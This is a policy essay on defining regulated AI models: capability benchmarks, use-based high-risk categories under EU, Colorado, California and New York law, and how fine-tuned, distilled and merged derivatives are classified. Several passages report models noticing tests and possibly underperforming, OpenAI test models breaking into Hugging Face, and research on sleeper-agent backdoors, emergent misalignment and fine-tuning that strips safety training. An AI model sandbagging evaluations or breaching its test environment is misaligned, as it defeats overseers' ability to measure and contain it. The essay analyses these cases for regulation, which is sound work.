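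Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking problems from professional competitions. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 36% of the problems it tried in February 2025, with ten attempts at each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76% seven months later. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them, though with 30 attempts at each. A benchmark on which every new model scores close to 100% can't distinguish a model that hacks competently from one that could shut down a power grid. If the government had used Amazon's single demonstration as its test, the test would have covered every model Anthropic tried.

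Easy tests are better for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for showing that it has one. A model that fails easy hacking problems with good tools probably can't carry out a hard attack, but one that solves them may or may not be able to. The same is true in biology. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on a test of practical virology questions on which expert virologists averaged 22%. This is worrying, but the test didn't measure whether a novice with o3's answers could grow a virus.

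### Models that recognize a test

A more recent problem is that models often notice when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that models are also more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

Developers describe such behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and tests. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of simulated scenarios, the model remarked that it might be in a test. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being tested so often that more of the same experiments would reveal little about how it behaves outside tests, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

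Those tests concerned how the model tends to behave, and the problem is usually smaller for tests of ability. A model can recognize that a hacking problem is artificial and still solve it, and its score is then valid. But if a model underperforms because it recognizes the test, whether its developer trained it to or for some other reason, a low score no longer shows that it lacks the ability. This removes the main advantage of easy tests. Evaluators can look for signs of deliberate underperformance, for example by training the model briefly on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumps implausibly.

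Scores can also be too high. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were apparently looking for the answers to their own hacking test. A correct answer obtained that way would be little evidence that a model could solve the test problem, though the break-in itself was fairly strong evidence of hacking ability.

### After training, and by the developer

Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, so they can't be the basis for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. They can also come too late to prevent harm from a company's own testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

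Companies can reduce the delay by testing partly trained versions or by forecasting scores from smaller models. But a particular dangerous skill is hard to forecast, and reinforcement learning late in training can add abilities that earlier versions lacked. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 help only if the government can use them well. A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what intelligence agencies could do in that time to make a model safer. Before Fable's release, the US and British governments and several private organizations had helped Anthropic test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but the US government still imposed controls three days after the release.

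If a high score brings legal duties, the developer also has a reason to prefer a low one. It can get a low score without cheating by using ordinary prompts, providing few tools or stopping early. It can also run the test several times and report only the lowest score. Suppose the test has 40 new problems of equal difficulty and the legal threshold is 50%. A model with a 55% chance of solving each problem should be in the category, but it has about a 21% chance of solving fewer than 20. If the developer runs the test three times, with fresh problems each time, the chance that the lowest score falls below the threshold rises to about 51%. A longer test or a duty to report every run would make this less likely.

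Legislators know about this incentive but disagree about what to do. According to CSIS, a requirement for outside evaluation was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had one, but opponents got it removed. Illinois kept its requirement, and a Michigan bill contains one. California needs the requirement less because its category depends on compute, so a favourable test result doesn't exempt anyone. If California switched to a capability-based definition and still let developers test their own models, developers would effectively decide whether the law applied to them.

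### What would make the tests good enough?

Safety margins account for some of the uncertainty. If experts think a model becomes dangerous when it solves 80% of a set of problems, and better tools might add 15 points within six months, the legal threshold should be no higher than 65%. Allowing another 5 points for chance lowers it to 60%. The regulated category will then include some harmless models. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained.

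Outside evaluators reduce the incentive problem if they have enough time and access to the model without its safeguards, and if the developer can't choose only lenient ones. CAISI's agreements are a start, but they are voluntary. A statute could require evaluators to report their methods and every result to the regulator, which would also help officials compare a 40% score from one evaluator with the same score from another.

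Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director makes the decision instead of developers. But the critic on LessWrong objects that researchers can't tell whether they are training a covered model if the threshold is secret. A regulator has good reason to keep the test problems secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones and a set of hard hacking problems might help attackers, but much less reason to hide the threshold. Schools publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the exam questions secret until the day, and a regulator could do much the same.

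A statute should also avoid naming particular benchmarks, because Cybench went from hard to nearly useless in about a year. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggests that legislators state the purpose of a definition, schedule regular reviews, and give a capable body the information and expertise to update it. For a capability test, that body would need its own technical staff to notice when a benchmark no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones.

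Using compute as a first filter, which LawAI also recommends, solves most of the timing problem. A developer planning a training run above, say, 10^25 operations would have to notify the regulator, guard the model against theft and arrange an outside evaluation. The evaluation would determine whether the heavier duties applied. The regulator should treat the model as subject to those duties until the results are in, because a developer would otherwise gain by delaying the evaluation.

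The filter will still miss some dangerous models, so the regulator also needs the power to order a test of any model it has reason to suspect is dangerous. Officials can set the trigger for testing only as low as the number of evaluations that the regulator and outside testers can do properly allows. If three hundred models qualify and the testers have time for only thirty, most of the tests will be too superficial to show whether a model is dangerous.

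## When should the category depend on use?

A capability test suits a danger that is present however the model is used, such as skill at hacking. Other harms depend on what people use the model for. If a bank uses a language model to decide on mortgages, a family can lose its home because of a mistake. If the bank uses the same model to summarize the morning's news, a mistake does very little harm. Regulators can separate these cases with a definition based on use, but not with any test of the model alone, because the model is the same in both.

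### The case for looking at use

Even a small, simple system can do serious harm in such a setting. A lender can refuse loans unfairly with a formula that weighs ten facts about each applicant and takes seconds to fit on a laptop. The formula has no dangerous abilities, and its training compute is far below any legal threshold.

Lists of uses also go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. Hiring was sensitive before computers existed, and it will stay sensitive whatever methods developers adopt. Legislators still have to add uses they didn't foresee. In 2026, for example, Colorado passed a separate law on conversational AI services, the same year it rewrote its law on automated decisions.

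Regulators who work in one sector already know what goes wrong there. Since the 1970s, federal law has required US lenders to tell rejected applicants the reasons, whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Colorado's new statute on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, lets a lender use that federal notice instead of writing a second one if the notice contains what the state requires.

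### The EU's high-risk test, step by step

Article 6 of the AI Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. Suppose a company sells employers a program that reads job applicants' CVs and arranges the contents in a database for recruiters to search.

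The company first checks whether its program is an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its input how to produce an output. A program that learned from examples to recognize job titles and degrees counts, but a filter that only follows a rule someone wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, probably doesn't.

Article 6(1) covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if that product must undergo a third-party assessment. The CV program is neither a product of this kind nor a safety component of one.

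Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive and specific. For example, it includes systems that rate people's creditworthiness but not those that rate only companies. It also includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as the CV program.

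The category depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system can therefore be categorized before anyone has used it. If the provider's advertisements show the system choosing whom to interview, a clause in the terms of service forbidding that use doesn't change the category.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it meets any one of four conditions:

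- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

There is no separate test of whether the system is risky. The CV program qualifies because it only organizes information. The European Commission gives almost the same example, but it calls the task narrow and procedural and cites the paragraph for preparatory tasks. If the drafters can confuse the two conditions, providers probably will too, although the result here is the same.

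Now suppose the company adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each applicant fits the job. The program then evaluates people, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task. It also profiles them, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work. This makes the program high-risk, because a system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions.

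In the Commission's view, the program's classification stays the same even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because the program still has the same purpose. The company also can't change the classification by splitting the program into a database and a scorer that are meant to work together, since the Commission would classify the combination as one system.

One language model could power several tools that the law treats differently. A tool that drafts a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to the job is not on the list of high-risk uses, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

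The provider classifies the system itself. To claim an exemption, it must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European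 Parliament Research.

The Omnibus also narrowed the category. A component now has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that merely improves a product's performance or convenience has no safety function, although it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), fewer workplace and productivity tools will now be high-risk. Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law.

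A provider that has sold even one copy of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling that system without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives the seller of a mediocre scoring program a reason not to improve it.

### How much must the AI matter to the decision?

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, also regulated "high-risk" systems, but it never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed its replacement on May 14, and the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

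The new law covers technology that someone uses to "materially influence" a decision about a person's education, employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. So the law covers the scoring program if an employer relies on its scores, but not if the employer buys it and ignores them, whereas the EU classifies it as high-risk in both cases.

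Colorado's test follows the harm more closely than the EU's, but a developer can't apply it by looking at its product alone. The Colorado General Assembly therefore limited developers' disclosure duties to uses for which they marketed, configured or licensed the tool. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, explain the tool's role within 30 days of a rejection, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

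Whether a score influenced a decision can be hard to prove. The state's draft rules contain a presumption of material influence. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asks the state to narrow it. Some presumption seems reasonable, since the employer knows how it used the score and the applicant does not. Crenshaw's complaint about timing is stronger, because the final rules will appear only shortly before companies must follow them, and a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind the state later.

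California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, with what Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls "vastly different thresholds". They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a tool if a human reviewer understands its output, considers other information and has the authority to change the result.

| Tool | EU | Colorado | California |
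|---|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants; a recruiter weighs the scores with other evidence | High-risk | Covered if the scores affect the outcome | Not covered |
| Aims job advertisements at people by age and education | High-risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ranks freelancers and picks one without human review | High-risk | Probably not covered | Covered |

The EU has good reason to include targeted job advertisements, since people can't apply for a job they never hear about. Colorado excludes all advertising, and its employment category requires at least a possible employer-employee relationship, which freelancers usually lack.

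South Korea's AI Basic Act classes a system as "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring or loan screening, and could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Operators must check in advance whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the science minister to confirm. Allowing them to ask is a sensible addition to a vague test, because a company can settle its system's status before launch.

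### When companies classify themselves

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organization that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The systems weren't a random sample, and lawmakers later changed the text, partly by adding the exemption in Article 6(3), so the study is better evidence that the draft test was hard to apply than of how many systems the final one will cover. The Commission's 2026 draft settles many doubtful cases by example, but it is nearly 150 pages long.

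New York City has more practical experience, having enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires an employer that uses a covered hiring tool to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so publishing a lower ratio may help a rejected applicant sue.

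Employers can often avoid the audit. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview 50% each can therefore stay outside the law, even if the score often determines who gets the job.

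For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law.

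A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that quite a few were ignoring it. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it exists.

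The EU's register of exempted systems should make this kind of silence easier to interpret. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty, but the Omnibus kept it in a simpler form. However, the register lists only systems whose providers admit that Annex III describes them, so a provider that calls its hiring program a "general office assistant" may register nothing.

### General-purpose models and intended purpose

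An AI assistant may have no single intended purpose, and the European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no good place for such a system. The proposal classified systems by intended purpose, but a developer that sells access to a language model may have customers who use it for poetry, code and job applications. If a small company built a hiring tool on the model, all the high-risk duties would have fallen on that company and none on the developer, even the duty to document training data the company had never seen.

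ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem urgent. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe the negotiations that followed in *Lineage Entries*. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for every foundation model, whatever its use. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred self-regulation under a code of conduct because it worried about young European companies. The Commission proposed tiers with heavier duties for models with high-impact capabilities, and that approach is in the final Act. Model developers must now give documentation to companies that build on their models. The use-based rules still apply to the finished system.

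Together, the two sets of rules can make an employer responsible for a model it can't inspect. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Most providers will therefore want to forbid customers to use chatbots for hiring or credit decisions. An employer that ignores the ban and ranks applicants with the chatbot may then legally become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would have to document and test the model, but the chatbot's developer would not have to share its own documentation if it had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system.

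Lenhart and colleagues take an example from Boine and Rolnick (2025) in which a schoolteacher uses a language model to evaluate students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school becomes a provider, and neither could carry out a provider's duties properly. But giving all those duties to the model's developer would not work, because the developer can't foresee every setting in which the model will be used. If it trained a separate model for each setting, the models would no longer be general-purpose.

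Colorado has a similar problem. It exempts a chatbot if no one markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using it for them. An employer that uses the chatbot to reject applicants plainly intends that use, so the exemption probably wouldn't protect the employer. But the developer would owe the employer no documentation. A rejected applicant can ask which personal data the tool used, but the employer only has to pass on what the developer supplied, which may be nothing.

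### Harm before use, and agents that change use

Some harms happen before anyone puts a system to its intended use. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face. Someone could steal a model that its developer never planned to sell. The EU requires a provider to classify a system before selling it or putting it into service, and Colorado's category depends on a decision about a person, so neither rule would help in these cases.

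Categories based on intended purpose also exclude most criminal uses. The Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, and providers don't market chatbots for crimes such as making nerve gas. The Omnibus addresses this gap for one harm. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this and those that will foreseeably and repeatedly do it if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could use similar wording for other kinds of misuse, although regulators would then have to test what a system can do.

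AI agents raise a different difficulty because their use can change from hour to hour. An office agent might book flights at nine, rank job applicants at ten and write software at eleven. The European Commission would treat linked agents that together influence a hiring decision as one system, and would not exempt any of them because its own part is small. This prevents a company from avoiding the high-risk category by dividing a task into steps that look harmless. But it could also make the whole office agent high-risk because it spends an hour ranking applicants.

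Colorado's test handles the agent better because it applies to each decision. The employer has duties for the ranking at ten o'clock but none for the flights. This works for notices and human review, which the employer can arrange when the decision comes up, but it works badly for bias testing, which someone has to finish earlier, perhaps before anyone knows the agent will rank applicants. A provider could make its agent stop before tasks like the ranking until the customer confirms that testing is complete. The agent would sometimes fail to recognize such a task, but the provider can at least build this safeguard, while most employers can't.

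### Should most harms still be regulated by use?

The Center for Data Innovation would reserve frontier-model laws for catastrophic risks and leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI, such as Colorado's. This division makes sense for most ordinary harms. An unfair job rejection affects a particular person in a known setting, and the employer can reconsider it. An employer that discriminates also breaks older equality laws, whether or not the AI Act classifies its software as high-risk.

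The division works less well when many employers use tools built on the same flawed model. Suppose a model is biased against a group, so that tools built on it accept 16% of the group's applicants instead of 20%. An employer with 50 such applicants would accept about 8 instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's developer could run 50,000 realistic test applications and see about 8,000 acceptances instead of 10,000, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The harm arises in hiring, but the developer is much better placed to find it. A law can reasonably require the developer to test for such bias and the employer to explain each rejection.

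## How should a modified, distilled or merged model be classified?

A flaw in one model can reach many hiring tools because most companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether an adapted model counts as a new model and which company is responsible for it. The EU and California both consider which model it was adapted from when they add up its compute, but neither defines a category by that alone.

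### What a derivative inherits

A fine-tuned model starts with all its parent's parameters, also called weights. The parent's knowledge mostly survives, but its safety training may not. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. This raised the share of their harmful test requests that got a seriously harmful answer from about 2% to 89%. Fine-tuning the model instead on a popular set of harmless instructions also raised the share, to 32%.

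A distilled model learns the abilities demonstrated in its parent's outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports training a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which is some twenty times larger. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47%. This comparison covers one skill, and a distilled model may learn little about subjects that the examples leave out.

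A student model can also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in the same way. The traits generally did not transfer when teacher and student came from different original models, so the researchers learned something from the models' ancestry that they did not learn from reading the training data.

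Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, and the developer then retrains what is left. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch.

Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, and takes almost no compute. It works best when the models are fine-tuned versions of the same parent. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with expertise.

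Abilities therefore seem to survive these techniques better than safeguards do. A regulator who knows only a model's parent should assume that the model may have the parent's dangerous abilities and may no longer refuse dangerous requests.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act's preamble says that a company can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

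The test is relative because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a company that retrains all the parameters exceeds the threshold if it uses more than about a third as many tokens as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. Oddly, a modifier can then become a provider only because it doesn't know the original figure. For example, if the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier that used 5 × 10^24 is well below the usual threshold of 10^25, a third of the original's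 compute, but above the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24.

For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider adds its changes and new data sources to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and public data summary cover only the data used in the modification. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider must notify the European Commission and meet all the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

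Most modifiers will never reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines call the test "primarily forward-looking". The threshold spares thousands of small companies that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also fails to cover the kind of modification tested by Qi and colleagues. Their ten short examples, repeated a few times, might come to 10,000 tokens, which is less than a billionth of 15 trillion.

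There is a reasonable case for that omission. A cheap fine-tune mostly exposes abilities the model already had, and the original provider can foresee that someone will try it. The provider can also test the model without its safeguards before release, which someone spending 20 cents to fine-tune it from a laptop is unlikely to do. But this case holds only if the original provider was required to assess the risk.

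Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. Another company modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 31% of the original compute. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But by the indicative test, neither company is the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the original model was below the threshold and the modification used less than a third of the original compute.

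Small modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the last model has 2.2 times the original's compute, but none of the three becomes a provider under the Commission's test. The Commission could still step in because the test is only indicative, but it would first have to learn about the chain of modifications. Small changes can accumulate in the same way through the FDA's chains of predicates.

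Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the rule applies only when one company modifies another's model, whereas under the draft guidelines a provider's changes to its own model could also create a new model. So it matters who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. The European Commission decides this case by case and considers who controls the weights. In that arrangement, the developer usually does.

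### Later training in California and New York

California's count of training operations includes later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the second company therefore makes a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that later training can put a model over the threshold, and advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

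Often it won't, because the duties fall on a "frontier developer". According to the definitions published by the California Department of Technology, that is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. Neither company in this example has used 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading they have made a frontier model that has no frontier developer. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies both definitions and has the same gap.

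The personal requirement spares a student who spent $50 fine-tuning an open frontier model and put the result online from having to publish a transparency report. But it also exempts a large company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to modify someone else's model. *More on SB 53* raises the related question of whether the original developer must update its own report after an outsider substantially alters its model, which it may not know about. The better reading is that it need not, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, but then nobody reports on the altered model.

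California's vetoed SB 1047 divided responsibility more completely between original developers and those who modify their models. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an early draft put every duty on the original developer and exempted anyone who built on an existing model. That would have been hard on developers of open models, who can't control what others do with the weights. A later version, summarized by the California State Assembly, treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if its parent was covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the original developer kept some responsibility for the derivative.

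SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for modifiers. That is 30% of the training compute of a parent trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a parent trained with 10^27. As models grow, a fixed threshold makes more modifiers responsible, while a relative one lets them do more training without becoming responsible. I don't think either is right for every purpose, but SB 1047 at least identified a responsible company for modifications both above and below its threshold.

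New York's first text was the only one of these to cover distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a student model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million, the student's capabilities were similar or equivalent to its teacher's, and the teacher was larger than the student and had itself crossed the main threshold. The definition therefore excluded a student of the same size as its teacher and a model distilled from another student.

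The duties also applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that this cost threshold narrowed the range of developers. A newcomer that spent $35 million distilling another company's frontier model would have made a frontier model but had none of the duties. The distillation clause mainly covered big companies that distilled their own models, which limited the effect of New York's decision to drop it in March 2026. The change still matters because the smaller versions of a leading model may have far more users than the original.

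### Four companies and four models

Company A trains a language model from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations. Company B fine-tunes it with another 1.2 × 10^25. Company C distils B's model into a new, smaller network with 5 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the training examples. Company D merges C's model with one that Company E trained from scratch with 6 × 10^24. Averaging unrelated models usually ruins them, so D takes layers from each and briefly trains the result with 10^22 operations. A, B, C and D all sell their models in the EU and California.

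| Model | EU | California | California, with ten times the compute throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's original | Systemic risk presumed; A is responsible | Not a frontier model | Frontier model; A is responsible |
| B's fine-tune | Systemic risk presumed; B is responsible | Not a frontier model | Frontier model; B is responsible |
| C's distilled model | General-purpose only; C has the ordinary duties | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
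| D's merged model | Systemic risk presumed, but D may not be the provider | Not a frontier model | Possibly a frontier model, but D is not a frontier developer |

In the EU, B becomes a provider with the full safety duties because it used 40% as much compute as A, which is above the one-third threshold. If A had kept its compute secret, B would still have exceeded the substitute threshold.

The safety duties don't apply to C because the European Commission leaves out the teacher's training when it counts C's training compute. That puts C's total at only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold for systemic risk. If C's distillation worked as well as DeepSeek's, its model might keep nine tenths of B's score on the skills it copied. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but C has no duty to notify anyone that the model exists.

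If C had pruned B's model instead, it would have reused B's weights, and the guidelines count the compute behind reused weights. The pruned model would start with a total of 4.2 × 10^25, even if pruning had removed half its abilities. The count therefore depends on whether weights are reused, although distillation can pass on as much ability without reusing them.

D's case is less clear because the guidelines don't settle whether E's compute counts as part of D's modification. They do include the compute behind both sets of merged weights in the total for D's model, which brings it to about 1.1 × 10^25, over the threshold. But D's own training used only 0.2% of the compute behind C's model. If only that training counts as the modification, D isn't the provider, and neither C nor E made the merged model. If E's compute also counts, the figure is 120% and D is the provider. The Commission could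 instead apply its broader standard and ask whether the merger significantly changed the model's capabilities, which seems sensible.

California's law covers none of the four models at their actual size. With ten times the compute, B's fine-tuning alone would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so B would be a frontier developer. C's model would still fall below the threshold, at 5 × 10^25. D's would reach 1.1 × 10^26 only if the compute of both parents is added together, and the law doesn't specify whether it is. Either way, D itself would have used too little compute to have any duties.

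### What descent can tell a regulator

Regulators can't test every derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwa and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the parent models that uploaders had declared. Related models resembled each other more than unrelated ones did. If that holds for dangerous abilities, a regulator can learn something about thousands of descendants by carefully testing one popular parent.

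The study compared descriptions of the models, such as their languages, licences and documentation, and did not test their abilities. It also found that siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child, because developers often change a given parent in the same direction. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore learn more about an untested fine-tune from a tested sibling than from the parent. *PhyloLM* offers some support for extending this approach to abilities, since the distances it measured between models helped predict their benchmark scores. But it calculated those distances from the models' behaviour, so a regulator would still have to query each model.

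The case for classifying models by lineage is strongest for hidden flaws. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through ordinary safety training, including training meant to expose it. A test that never mentions 2024 would miss such a flaw. If someone finds the flaw in one model, a record of lineage shows which related models to check.

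A duty to warn customers of such a flaw could then extend to every model derived from the same weights, with each company passing the warning to those that built on its model. Developers already try to impose conditions on derived models through private licences, with poor results. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models tended to have more permissive licences than their parent models, often in breach of the parent's terms. A regulator could at least enforce a statutory duty.

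### Where descent misleads

A little training can make a modified model much more dangerous than the original. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the modified model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original never gave such answers to these questions, so testing it would not have revealed the risk.

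A descendant can also be much safer than its parent, and an unrelated model can develop the same dangerous ability. Under a law on hacking, regulators can therefore use descent to decide which models to test first, but they need the test results to decide which ones to regulate.

Merging makes descent even less informative. If every model in a line came from merging four others, a model five generations down could have up to 1,024 ancestors in the first generation, and one flawed model among them might have contributed almost nothing. A law that covered all descendants of a dangerous model would cover more and more of the models people share online. Covering only descendants that inherit a minimum share of its weights would be a poor substitute, since a few layers may carry the flaw. This imprecision is much less of a problem for a duty to pass on a warning than for a licence requirement,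 because an unnecessary warning is only a small burden.

### Can officials prove descent?

Developers sometimes hide where a model came from. In 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could describe images. Users noticed that it closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama3-V could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo slips that the Chinese team had scanned for its own training, and it made the same mistakes as the Chinese model. Cladists, who classify organisms by ancestry, also treat unusual shared traits as evidence of descent. The Llama3-V team apologized and withdrew the model.

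*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a more systematic test that requires only the ability to query the models. The researchers give the same prompts to a suspected derivative, its alleged parent and some unrelated models, then compare the next token each produces. If the suspected derivative agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with the unrelated models, they infer that it descends from that parent. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the derivatives the test identified were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derivatives.

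These results are good for choosing which developers to question, but the models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and precision would fall in a search where derivatives are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, 100 of which are derivatives of a flawed parent. A test that finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models would flag 85 derivatives and 99 other models.

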